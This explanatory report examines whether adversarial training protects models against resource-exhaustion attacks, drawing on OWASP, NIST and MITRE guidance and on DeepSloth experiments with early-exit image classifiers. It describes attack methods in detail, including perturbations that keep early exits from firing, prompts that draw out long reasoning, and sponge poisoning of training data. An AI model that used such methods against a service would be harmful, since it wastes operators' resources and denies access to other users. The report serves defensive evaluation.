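# Does adversarial training protect language models against resource-exhaustion attacks?

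## The recommendation and the terms it uses

In a resource-exhaustion attack, an attacker uses one or more inputs to try to increase the time, energy or money needed to run an AI model. The model's answers may stay correct, but the service slows down for other users, costs its operator more than planned, or stops responding. Researchers also call these sponge, slowdown, energy-latency or denial-of-service attacks. As one defence, security guidance recommends adversarial training, in which developers expose a model to hostile inputs while it learns. The method has a long record against accuracy attacks, in which someone changes an input so that the model gives a wrong answer, but few experiments have tested it against inputs that make a model slow.

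### What official guidance recommends

The recommendation appears in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025). OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit whose ranked lists of software risks many security teams use as checklists. This entry is tenth on its 2025 list for applications that use large language models. It covers most of the ways users can make such an application do more work than its operator wants: floods of requests, oversized inputs, unusually demanding queries, and "denial of wallet", where an attacker runs up the charges on a pay-per-use service. It also covers model extraction, or copying a model by querying it at length and training another model on the replies.

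The entry then lists fifteen mitigations. The eleventh, "Adversarial Robustness Training", consists of one sentence: "Train models to detect and mitigate adversarial queries and extraction attempts." OWASP cites no test of this advice. The entry's ten references include the paper that introduced sponge examples, which is about the attack, and a framework for defending against model extraction. The advice also groups resource exhaustion with extraction, although using up a model's computation has little in common with collecting its answers to copy it. It is also unclear what the training should achieve. A model could learn to recognise and refuse a hostile query, or to process it with an ordinary amount of computation, and a developer would need different training data for each. Nearly all the other mitigations act on the software around the model, for example by limiting input size, requests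 per user or time per request.

OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security software, unbounded consumption has risen from tenth place to sixth, and the entry now centres on cost asymmetry, where the attacker pays almost nothing to trigger computation that is expensive for the victim. Invicti reports that the measures are cost controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers for AI agents. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a firm that tests clients' security, gives the same measures and explains that the circuit breakers limit loops and recursion. Neither summary mentions adversarial training, but neither is a full list of mitigations, so the 2025 sentence may well survive. However, the general advice that Invicti quotes from the new edition,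 "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled," suggests otherwise.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies the two threats separately. It classes the accuracy attack, which it calls evasion, as a violation of integrity, and the energy-latency attack as a breakdown of availability, meaning that the attack interferes with other people's timely and reliable access to the system. It includes adversarial training among its mitigations for evasion. It also discusses mitigations for poisoning and privacy attacks, but it describes the energy-latency attack in one sentence and offers no mitigations for it. Its index lists the energy-latency attack only under predictive AI, which includes classifiers, and not under generative AI, although the amount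 of computation a chatbot uses varies far more with its input than a classifier's usually does.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a US nonprofit's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, covers the attack in more detail. It has one entry for denial of AI service and another for "cost harvesting", which aims to cause financial harm. The second entry describes resource-intensive queries, cites sponge examples, and notes that a few such queries may be harder to detect and block than a flood of simple ones. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the catalogue, lists two conventional mitigations for denial of AI service: screening queries beforehand or timing out the resource-intensive ones, and limiting how many queries a user can send. MITRE also recommends adversarial training, under the name "Model Hardening". CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, an older copy of the catalogue from Luxembourg's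 computer incident response centre, says this measure is meant to make models robust to adversarial inputs, but doesn't mention how much computation those inputs require. Official guidance therefore offers little support for adversarial training as a defence against resource exhaustion beyond the one sentence from 2025.

### Why a model's cost depends on its input

An attacker can increase the computation a model does only if that amount depends on the input. A conventional image classifier performs nearly the same arithmetic on every picture of a given size, so there is little to exploit. Many newer models vary their computation with the input, often to save computation on easy inputs.

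The simplest case is an early-exit (or multi-exit) model. It has small classifiers after several of its layers and stops at the first classifier that meets a stopping rule, such as being at least 90% confident. The model may stop after a few layers for a clear photograph of a cat but use every layer for a blurred one. Researchers measure the computation saved with a score called efficacy, which ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means that every input goes through every layer. The attacker looks for an input that never meets the stopping rule.

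A text generator's computation varies for another reason, the length of its reply. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time until it produces an end-of-sequence token. Each new token requires another pass through the network, so a reply of 2,000 tokens takes about twenty times as many passes as a reply of 100. Unless the operator sets a token cap, a hard limit that the serving software enforces, the reply's length depends on the model's output, which the prompt influences.

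Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and generating these reasoning tokens takes computation like generating any others. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports an attack that drew tens of thousands of reasoning tokens from a single innocuous-looking prompt.

Gu and colleagues group most of these attacks under the term "intermediate-work amplification". The computation includes a stage that takes more work as some count rises, such as the number of layers, tokens or reasoning steps, and the attacker inflates that count. Object detectors also have such a stage. They propose many candidate boxes around possible objects and then discard the duplicates, and in common implementations the work of this second step grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes.

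A resource-exhaustion attack differs from ordinary denial of service, in which an attacker overwhelms a network with volume. One well-formed request of normal size can do disproportionate damage, so it passes filters that count requests or measure their length. The most similar attacks in conventional software use inputs that force a program onto its slowest path, such as a string that makes a pattern-matching routine try an enormous number of combinations. Because the model's prediction may not change, often by the attacker's design, an operator who monitors only answer quality may see nothing wrong.

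### Sponge examples

The threat in its present form dates from a 2021 security conference paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues on "sponge examples", inputs that soak up energy and time. In their survey *Energy-Latency Attacks*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) credit the paper with bringing availability into a field that had until then studied whether attackers could corrupt a network's answers or steal its secrets. Some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so to attack image classifiers, Shumailov and colleagues searched for pictures that left as few zeros as possible inside the network. To attack language models, they searched for text that enlarged the network's internal representations or, without any access to the model's internals, for text that lengthened its response time. In a case study on Microsoft Azure's translation service, they increased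 the response time by a factor of 6,000. Other researchers soon built equivalents for early-exit classifiers, translation systems, image captioners, object detectors and speech recognisers.

Most of these later attacks could use existing methods. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues explain that many accuracy attacks become energy-latency attacks when the attacker changes the objective of the search. An algorithm that used to adjust an image until the classifier was wrong now adjusts it until the classifier is slow. Because the same kind of search produces both attacks, it is natural to hope that one kind of training will stop both, which probably explains much of the appeal of adversarial training here.

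### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training was developed in response to accuracy attacks, particularly the discovery that a change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong label with high confidence. Vassilev and colleagues credit Goodfellow and colleagues with the method and Madry and colleagues with developing it further.

In ordinary training, the developer shows the model a batch of examples with their correct labels, computes a loss that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Adversarial training inserts a step before the adjustment. For each example, an attack algorithm searches for the change that raises the current model's loss the most, within limits that the developer has set. For images the usual limit is that no pixel may move by more than a small amount. The developer then computes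 the loss on the changed examples, still with their original, correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce that. On the next batch the search starts again, because the weights have moved and the old changes may no longer do much harm. The standard formula puts both steps in one line:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

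The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The model *f*, with weights θ, receives an input *x* plus a change δ, and the loss *L* compares its output with the correct answer *y*. The inner maximum means that the attacker picks the change in the allowed set Δ that raises the loss most. The expectation 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over the training data, and the outer minimum means that the developer chooses the weights that make the average as small as possible.

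In practice, the attack algorithm approximates the inner maximum with a series of small steps, each of which follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With ten such steps, each adjustment of the weights requires about eleven forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. The result also depends on how well the algorithm searches. Vassilev and colleagues write that stronger attacks during training yield more resilient models. They count adversarial training among only three classes of defence against evasion that have held up. The other two are randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over noisy copies of the input, and formal verification, which tries to prove that no allowed change to the input can alter the answer. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, which are those no attacker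 has changed.

The loss *L* and the allowed set Δ are the two parts of the formula that matter for resource exhaustion. The standard loss measures error and has no term for layers, tokens or seconds, so a developer who wants protection against slow answers has to add one or hope that training reduces computation as a side effect. For images, Δ can limit pixel changes, which is a sensible model of someone who tampers with a photograph and wants to escape notice. But users of a public chatbot can type anything, so the developer has no obvious limit to set. Text is also harder to search than images, because a gradient method can make small changes to continuous pixel values, while a word can only be replaced with another word.

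### Why the attack has to adapt

Suppose an attacker has found prompts that make a model do ten times its normal work. The developer trains the model on those prompts, runs them again and measures only twice the normal work. This result shows only that the old prompts have become less effective, because they were found by searching against the model as it was before this training. A new search against the trained model might find other prompts that make it do nine times the normal work.

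An adaptive attack is one that the tester optimises afresh against the defended model, with knowledge of the defence. Researchers studying accuracy attacks came to insist on adaptive attacks after a series of defences failed, and Vassilev and colleagues recount several of these failures. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. Another group showed that several defences had worked by masking gradients, which hides the information an attack algorithm uses to direct its search but leaves the weakness in place. With an approximate gradient, the attacks succeeded again. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented thirteen published defences and urged researchers to design an adaptive attack for every new one, since testing against well-known attacks is not enough. The same standard applies to defences against attacks that slow a model's answers, because an attacker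 who can query the trained model can search again, and the energy-latency attack, in the NIST taxonomy, requires only query access.

Resource use under an adaptive attack still has to be compared with the model's ordinary behaviour. An early-exit model could learn from its training to run every input through every layer. No attack could slow it further, so the ratio of attacked to clean resource use would be 1, but the early exits would no longer save any computation. A text generator could learn to stop after one sentence whatever the request, which would keep its resource use low under attack but make it useless to customers. Comparisons between studies are also unreliable because, as Gu and colleagues point out, some researchers report multiples of the normal response time and others report milliseconds, arithmetic operations, joules or token counts. It is sounder to compare the same model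 before and after training, in the same units, with a new attack search run against the trained model. The comparison should measure whether resource use on attacked inputs falls, and how resource use and accuracy change on clean ones.

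## How robustness to slow answers differs from robustness to wrong answers

Standard adversarial training searches for the input change that most increases a model's error, then trains the model on the result. An attacker who wants slow answers searches for changes that increase response time, and usually finds different inputs. Standard adversarial training may therefore do little to protect a model against slowdown attacks.

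### Two objectives

In the notation of the training formula, someone who wants a wrong answer looks for the change δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

while someone who wants a slow answer looks for the one that solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; C\big(f_{\theta},\, x+\delta\big)$$

Here *C* measures the resources used to process the input, in units such as layers, tokens or joules. The correct answer *y* doesn't appear in the second expression, so the attacker doesn't need to make the model's answer wrong.

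Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, adapted accuracy attacks to slow down early-exit image classifiers. Their attack pushes the model's internal classifiers towards a uniform distribution, in which every label has the same probability, rather than towards a wrong label. A uniform distribution is the least confident output possible, so it fails the usual rules for stopping early. One variant tilts the target slightly towards the right label, to slow the model while keeping its answers correct.

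A developer who wants to train against high cost can write the goal like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\, L\big(f_{\theta}(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; C\big(f_{\theta},\, x+\delta\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. The second is the most computation an attacker can force, multiplied by a weight λ that sets how much extra error the developer will accept to save one unit of computation. Neither term penalizes wrong answers on attacked inputs, so a developer who also needs correct answers there has to add the standard adversarial loss as a third term and search for both kinds of attack during training.

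Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, used a simpler version of this objective, with no inner search. They studied attackers who tamper with training so that the finished model wastes energy on every input. The attacker minimises the task loss minus λ times the energy used, and the victim can repair the model by training it further to minimise the task loss plus λ times the energy used. The repair worked but required extra training. It reduced energy use on ordinary inputs, which does not guarantee that it would do so on inputs an attacker has searched for.

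A developer can also replace the weight with a limit. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculate how many candidate boxes a processor can handle in the time available for each video frame, about 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. They then require an object detector to stay below that number under attack. This suits a system with a deadline, because finishing well before the deadline has little extra value. The right limit for a chatbot is less clear.

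### Wrong and cheap, right and costly

A 12-layer early-exit model might stop as soon as one of its classifiers is at least 90% confident. The usual loss is then the negative natural logarithm of the probability that this classifier gives the right label.

| Input | Output of the classifiers | Answer | Layers run | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 on the right label at layer 4 | Right | 4 | 0.05 |
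| Accuracy attack | 0.97 on a wrong label at layer 4 | Wrong | 4 | At least 3.5 |
| Resource-exhaustion attack | 0.60 on the right label at every layer | Right | 12 | 0.51 |

The accuracy attack adds no computation, because the model assigns high confidence to a wrong answer and stops early. The resource-exhaustion attack triples the computation but leaves the answer right. Standard adversarial training looks for inputs with the highest loss, so it would choose the accuracy attack's input, with a loss of 3.5, over the resource-exhaustion input, with a loss of 0.51. Hong and colleagues confirmed on real classifiers that accuracy attacks mostly fail to cause delays.

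Standard adversarial training could give some protection against slowdown attacks. Attackers who want wrong answers and attackers who want slow ones both have to reduce the model's confidence in the right label. If no allowed change could push that confidence below 0.9 at layer 4, the model would stop there with the right answer and both attacks would fail. But to resist accuracy attacks, a model only needs to keep the right label ahead of the others, and a confidence of 0.6 is enough for that. If an attacker could lower the confidence to 0.6 at every layer but no further, accuracy attacks would always fail, yet the attacker could still make the model run all 12 layers every time.

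The example also depends on the stopping rule. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) tests language models, some of which stop when several successive internal classifiers agree on a label, however confident they are. Such a model would stop early if each internal classifier gave the right label a confidence of 0.6, so the attacker has to make successive classifiers disagree.

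The amount of computation a text generator uses depends on when it produces the end-of-sequence token. Suppose the model has the same chance *p* of producing it at every step. The chance that the reply is exactly *n* tokens long is $(1-p)^{n-1}p$, and the average length is 1/*p*. With *p* = 0.01, the average reply has 100 tokens. If an attacker finds a prompt that lowers *p* to 0.001, the average rises to 1,000, and the chance of a reply longer than 1,000 tokens rises from about 1 in 23,000 to more than 1 in 3. In real models the chance of stopping varies, since they rarely end in the middle of a sentence, but a small drop in that chance at each natural ending has a similar effect.

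This change barely raises the standard loss, even though it multiplies the computation by ten. Suppose the correct reply has 100 tokens, including the end-of-sequence token. The part of the loss that comes from stopping or continuing rises from 0.056 to 0.070 per token on average. A search for the highest loss would gain much more by making the model predict the wrong words.

### Why cost is harder to train on

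Training photographs are labeled with what they show, such as a cat, but not with how many layers a network should need to classify them. Even normal energy use is hard to know in advance. Cinà and colleagues found that untampered image classifiers on simulated hardware that skips multiplications by zero used 63% to 77% of the energy they would have used without skipping, depending on the network and dataset. They conclude that a customer could hardly set a sensible energy limit before the model was designed and trained.

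For text the problem is worse, because some questions need long answers. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares reasoning length with accuracy at different levels of difficulty. The model was usually right on easy questions at almost any length, and usually wrong on the hardest ones at any length. Length mattered mainly for questions the model solved some of the time, where accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of its correct attempts. A length penalty that is harmless on easy questions could therefore significantly reduce accuracy on these.

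*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) estimates the right length in hindsight, as the first point in the reasoning at which the model already has the correct answer. Estimates from different models agreed moderately well, and many problems that drew long reasoning turned out to need little or none. But the method requires the correct answer, which is available for a developer's training problems but not for the prompts an operator receives from strangers. The weight λ also has no standard value. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that the best strength for a length penalty varies with the training method and the model.

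Some developers adjust the penalty to the difficulty of the problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty on correct answers to problems the model seldom solves, so the model can reason for longer. This makes sense for honest users, but an attacker can probably exploit it by writing prompts that resemble hard problems. Gu and colleagues point out that a crowded street scene or a difficult reasoning problem can use resources in the same pattern as an attack.

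The amount of computation is also hard to optimize directly, because training relies on gradients and the number of layers run is a whole number. If confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the classifier in the example still runs 12 layers, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show that the change was in the right direction. If confidence then passes 0.90, the number of layers suddenly drops. Developers and attackers both need a proxy, a smooth quantity that rises and falls with the actual amount of computation.

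The choice of proxy matters a great deal. Cinà and colleagues wanted to increase the number of non-zero values inside a network. An exact count jumps from 0 to 1 and is extremely hard to optimise, so they replaced it, for each value φ, with

$$\frac{\phi^2}{\phi^2+\sigma}$$

which is close to 0 when φ is tiny and close to 1 when φ is large. With σ = 0.0001, a value of 0.1 counts as 0.99 and a value of 0.001 counts as 0.01. A smaller σ imitates the true count more closely but brings back the sudden jump. They compared this with the proxy from the original sponge-example work, which measures the overall size of the values and not how many there are. In one test the older proxy *reduced* energy consumption by a quarter, although the aim was to raise it, and cut accuracy from 77% to 19%. On the same network and data, the smooth count raised consumption by 54%. A defender who picked a poor proxy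 could fail in the same way.

Adversarial training against latency attacks can sometimes use part of a model's ordinary loss. An object detector's loss includes an objectness loss, which measures how well the detector judges whether a region contains any object. Wang and colleagues altered images to raise this component and compared the detector's outputs with those on images altered by a latency attack. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of outputs point in the same direction, was between 0.875 and 0.95. For images altered to raise the classification component, it was between 0 and 0.2. Training the detector only against wrong labels would therefore use images whose effects on it have little resemblance to those of the images that slow it down.

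*Overload* (2023), which presents a latency attack on object detectors, rules out elapsed time as a direct training objective because it depends partly on how the computer schedules its work and what its memory cache holds. Language-model developers can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and receives a numerical reward for each. The reward can include a token count without any gradient through the count itself, though developers still have to find the hostile prompts.

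Developers usually decide when to stop training, and which version of a model to keep, by checking accuracy on held-out examples. This check can miss a severe loss of efficiency. In sponge-poisoning experiments by Cinà and colleagues, one tampered network was slightly more accurate than the original (80% against 77%), but the energy saved by skipping zeros fell from 37% to less than 4%.

### Two trivial solutions

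The table below compares four hypothetical versions of the 12-layer classifier on a task with two labels. They include the two useless models mentioned earlier, one that always stops early and one that always runs all 12 layers. The last two columns give the training objective for two values of λ. The objective is clean loss plus λ times the number of layers run under attack, so lower is better.

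| Model | Clean loss | Layers, clean | Layers, attacked | Attacked ÷ clean | Objective, λ = 0.03 | Objective, λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.20 | 4 | 12 | 3.0 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| Always stops at layer 1 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Always runs 12 layers | 0.20 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| Robust | 0.25 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The model that always stops at layer 1 does no better than a coin toss between two labels, which would also give a loss of 0.69. With the larger λ, it still beats the robust model. The smaller λ ranks the two correctly, but training still has to find the robust model, which may not exist for a given network and set of allowed changes.

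The model that always runs 12 layers scores the same as the undefended one because the objective counts only worst-case compute, which is 12 layers for both. The objective therefore does nothing to preserve early exits on clean inputs. A developer can correct this by adding a term for compute on clean inputs. The ratio of compute on attacked inputs to compute on clean inputs is even more misleading, because it ranks the robust model below both useless ones.

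Adversarial training can leave a model slow on all text, or faster but inaccurate. Coalson and colleagues trained early-exit language classifiers on adversarial text. With a cautious stopping rule, the trained models almost never stopped early on either clean or attacked text (efficacy 0.04 on both), so they only seemed robust. With a more eager rule, one model kept an efficacy of 0.65 under attack, but its accuracy was 53% on a task with two possible answers, little better than guessing.

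Text generators can stop too early even without an attacker, a familiar problem in work on reducing the compute used for reasoning. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes how accuracy collapses when a length penalty makes answers shorter than the model needs. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several safeguards, such as switching off the penalty when accuracy drops. Models can also fail in the opposite way, by writing until they reach the token cap. *Apriel-Reasoner* guards against this by always applying the full penalty to answers cut off at the maximum length.

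*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a standard reward of 1 − γ*l* for a correct answer of *l* tokens and 0 for a wrong one, where γ is a small weight. With γ = 0.0001, a correct answer gets 0.9 at 1,000 tokens and 0.5 at 5,000. Giving 0 to wrong answers is a common safeguard against the model giving up early, since it gains nothing from a short wrong answer. But a long wrong answer also gets 0, so the model has no incentive to be brief on questions it never solves. This weakness matters more under attack, because an attacker can send such questions deliberately.

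*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the loss of accuracy under length penalties to poor optimisation. With better training and a simple penalty for overlong answers, NVIDIA cut output length by more than 70% and exceeded the accuracy of all earlier baselines. This is good evidence that shorter answers need not be worse on ordinary questions, but little evidence about the longest answer a hostile prompt could draw from the same model.

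### What a fair test has to report

A fair test needs the before-and-after comparison of cost and clean accuracy described earlier, plus accuracy on attacked inputs, because a model might learn to dispose of hostile inputs quickly and wrongly. A reader also needs the following to interpret the results:

- A count of the work done, such as layers or tokens, together with the measured time and the hardware. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues warn that server response and network delay can distort latency figures. A count alone can mislead too. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on an object detector that multiplied the candidate boxes by about 188 but the total processing time by only 2.7.
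- Absolute costs as well as ratios. In one test by Hong and colleagues, an attack raised latency to about 11 milliseconds on two image datasets. That was roughly 22 times the normal figure on one and 1.5 times on the other, because the clean inputs differed. Gu and colleagues add that testers should match attacked inputs with comparable clean ones, and shouldn't choose the clean ones by looking at the results of the attack.
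- The share of the possible savings that the attack removes. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues give a formula for this: the extra computation under attack, divided by the difference between full and normal computation. In the table it is 100% for the undefended classifier and 12.5% for the robust one. For the model that always runs 12 layers the formula divides by zero, which at least shows that there were no savings to protect.
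- The spread of costs, including the slowest inputs. Gu and colleagues recommend the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles. Even without an attack, about one reply in a hundred from the generator with *p* = 0.01 is longer than 458 tokens, so a single long reply proves very little. The clean inputs should include hard ones, because those are where a cost penalty is most likely to reduce accuracy.
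- Any limits already in force. With a token cap of 500, the attacked generator averages about 394 tokens instead of 1,000, and the increase over clean replies shrinks from tenfold to about fourfold. The model itself is no more robust.
- The attacker's access, the changes allowed, and the effort spent on the new search against the trained model. A defence can look strong merely because the search was short.
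- Accuracy under ordinary accuracy attacks. Hong and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on slowdown examples lost its resistance to these, so protection against one threat may come at the expense of the other.

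## Image classifiers that can stop early

In 2021, Hong and colleagues presented the first direct test of adversarial training against slowdown attacks at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All their models classify small photographs, so the results don't carry over directly to language models. The experiment is still informative because they trained versions of one classifier on accuracy attacks, on slowdown attacks and on both, then tested each version against both kinds of attack.

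### The models and their efficacy

Hong and colleagues used two standard image collections, CIFAR-10, which has ten labels such as "truck" and "bird", and the harder Tiny ImageNet. They took three ordinary classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet, and added a small classifier, or exit, after each block of layers, for a total of 14, 27 and 14 exits respectively. These models stop when an exit's confidence is high enough. A fourth model, MSDNet, was designed for early exits and has six. It stops when an exit's output has low enough entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the labels.

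A lower confidence threshold saves more computation but causes more mistakes. Hong and colleagues chose the thresholds that saved the most computation while the model lost less than 5% of its best accuracy, and repeated some tests with a limit of 15%. The figures below use the 5% limit.

They calculated efficacy as the area under a curve that plots the share of test images a model has finished against the share of its full computation it has used. Suppose half the images exit after 20% of the computation and the other half run to the end. The curve is at 0 until the 20% mark and at 0.5 from there on, so the area is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The average image uses 60% of the full computation, so the model saves 40%. Efficacy is therefore roughly the share of computation saved. On CIFAR-10, the VGG-16 model had an efficacy of 0.77, so it used about 23% of its full computation on an average image.

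### Why accuracy attacks speed these models up

Hong and colleagues first tried four existing accuracy attacks. The basic one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which is commonly used in adversarial training. It alters an image in small steps, adjusting the image after each step to keep it within the allowed limit. Averaged PGD, a version for early-exit models, raises the average error over all exits rather than only the error at the last one. A universal attack looks for a single change that works on every image. Each entry in the table gives efficacy and then accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the last column shows DeepSloth, the slowdown attack that Hong and colleagues built next.

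| Network | No attack | PGD | Averaged PGD | Universal accuracy attack | DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.77 / 89% | 0.79 / 29% | 0.85 / 10% | 0.71 / 68% | 0.01 / 13% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.52 / 87% | 0.55 / 12% | 0.82 / 1% | 0.55 / 44% | 0.00 / 19% |
| MobileNet | 0.83 / 87% | 0.85 / 14% | 0.93 / 3% | 0.77 / 60% | 0.01 / 12% |

The accuracy attacks sharply reduced the models' accuracy but in most cases made the models faster. Efficacy rose in ten of the twelve combinations of attack and network, and the two decreases, both under the universal attack, were only 0.06. Averaged PGD reduced both accuracy and computation the most. On ResNet-56 it cut accuracy to 1% and raised efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82, because it made the early exits confident in wrong labels.

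Plots of the networks' internal features support this explanation. PGD barely changed the features of dog photographs in an early block of VGG-16, so the first exits still worked. In the middle blocks, it moved the features far into regions that the network confidently assigned to another class. DeepSloth changed the early features slightly more than PGD did and the middle ones less.

### How DeepSloth works

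DeepSloth keeps PGD's search but changes its goal. For an image *x*, it looks for a change *v* that solves

$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le 0.03} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} L\big(F_i(x+v),\, \bar{y}\big), \qquad \bar{y} = \left(\tfrac{1}{m}, \ldots, \tfrac{1}{m}\right)$$

Here $F_i$ is the output of exit *i*, *K* is the number of exits, *m* is the number of labels, and *L* is the usual classification loss. The limit keeps each pixel within 0.03 of its original value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is just under 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The target $\bar{y}$ gives every label the same probability, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. An exit that puts 95% on one label and divides the rest equally has a loss of 4.68 against this target. An exit that gives every label the same probability has a loss of 2.30, the lowest possible value. The sum covers all the exits before the last, so the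 search tries to push all of them toward the target at once.

This loss is the smooth proxy needed to search for slow inputs. A uniform output also has the highest possible entropy, so the same target works against MSDNet's stopping rule.

The search takes about as long as an ordinary accuracy attack. Hong and colleagues needed 44 seconds on one graphics processor to alter all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 38 seconds for PGD. Efficacy fell to 0.06 or less for every network on both image collections.

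The standard attack also cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89% to 13%, which an operator might notice. When Hong and colleagues used the variant that shifts the target towards the right label, accuracy under attack rose to 81%. Efficacy stayed at 0.02, meaning that almost every image still ran through the whole network.

Attackers with less access did less damage. Applying the same change to every image lowered VGG-16's efficacy only from 0.77 to 0.62, and using images altered to slow MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The tests of adversarial training used the strongest attack, in which the attacker knows the whole model and alters each image separately.

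### What adversarial training changed

Hong and colleagues ran these tests on VGG-16 and CIFAR-10. They first trained an ordinary VGG-16 on images altered by a ten-step PGD attack. Then they added the exits and trained those on altered images too, using a different attack for each version of the model. They attacked every version with DeepSloth and 20-step PGD attacks. Entries again give efficacy and accuracy.

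| Attack used to train the exits | Clean | PGD | Averaged PGD | DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training throughout) | 0.77 / 89% | 0.79 / 29% | 0.85 / 10% | 0.01 / 13% |
| PGD | 0.61 / 72% | 0.55 / 38% | 0.64 / 23% | 0.33 / 70% |
| Averaged PGD | 0.53 / 72% | 0.47 / 36% | 0.47 / 35% | 0.32 / 70% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 / 72% | 0.71 / 38% | 0.82 / 14% | 0.44 / 67% |
| DeepSloth and PGD | 0.61 / 73% | 0.55 / 38% | 0.63 / 23% | 0.33 / 70% |

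The model trained on PGD shows most clearly that a model can resist attacks that cause wrong answers and still be vulnerable to attacks that slow it down. Under DeepSloth its accuracy fell from 72% to 70%, but its efficacy fell from 0.61 to 0.33. The attack removed nearly half of the savings from stopping early, a loss that would not show up in a measurement of accuracy alone.

Training the exits on DeepSloth images gave a better result. Clean efficacy almost recovered, to 0.74, and efficacy under attack rose to 0.44, the highest in the experiment. Under plain PGD, the model was right 38% of the time, exactly as often as the model trained on PGD, so Hong and colleagues are only partly right that it lost its robustness to PGD attacks. It did lose robustness to the attacks designed for early-exit models. Under averaged PGD, its accuracy was 14%, compared with 35% for the model trained on that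 attack and 10% for the undefended one. Under a variant that chooses the most damaging of several candidate changes, it scored 21%, below even the undefended model's 27%.

The model trained on both kinds of image was almost identical to the one trained on PGD images alone, with the same efficacy on clean images and under DeepSloth. Hong and colleagues don't explain why the PGD images cancelled the gain. Perhaps a few early layers are too simple to classify PGD images well, so exits trained on those images seldom become reliable enough to use, even on clean images.

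It's also hard to tell which part of the training produced these results, because all four defended models started from a network already trained on PGD images. This shared start probably explains why they all have a clean accuracy of 72% or 73% and do about equally well under plain PGD. It may also account for much of the protection against slowdown. Separating the effects would require testing exits trained on DeepSloth images on an ordinary network, and ordinary exits on the network trained on PGD. Hong and colleagues report neither combination. The 17-point loss of accuracy therefore reflects the whole procedure, and training on slow inputs alone might reduce accuracy much less.

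### How limited the protection was

Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that adversarial training provides "limited protection" against slowdowns, but elsewhere in the paper they conclude that it's "not effective" against DeepSloth. Their numbers support the milder wording. The next table converts efficacy into the approximate share of full computation that each model used, and adds the share of the computation saved on clean inputs that the attack removed.

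| Attack used to train the exits | Computation, clean | Computation, attacked | Attacked ÷ clean | Savings removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training throughout) | 23% | 99% | 4.3 | 99% |
| PGD | 39% | 67% | 1.7 | 46% |
| DeepSloth | 26% | 56% | 2.2 | 41% |

Adversarial training made the attack much less effective. An attacker could remove nearly all of the undefended model's computational savings, but less than half of an adversarially trained model's. The model trained on PGD has the lowest ratio of attacked to clean computation, but only because it already used a lot of computation on clean images. It used more than the model trained on DeepSloth both with and without an attack.

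Whether the gain is worthwhile depends on how much of the traffic is hostile. If a share *f* of the images is under attack, the undefended model uses on average 0.23 + 0.76*f* of its full computation, the model trained on PGD uses 0.39 + 0.28*f*, and the one trained on DeepSloth uses 0.26 + 0.30*f*. PGD training saves computation only when more than a third of all images are hostile. Training on DeepSloth images breaks even at between 6% and 7%, a more plausible share for a service under attack. These break-even points don't include the loss of accuracy. An increase in the error rate on clean images from 11% to 28% would be unacceptable in many products, regardless of the computation saved.

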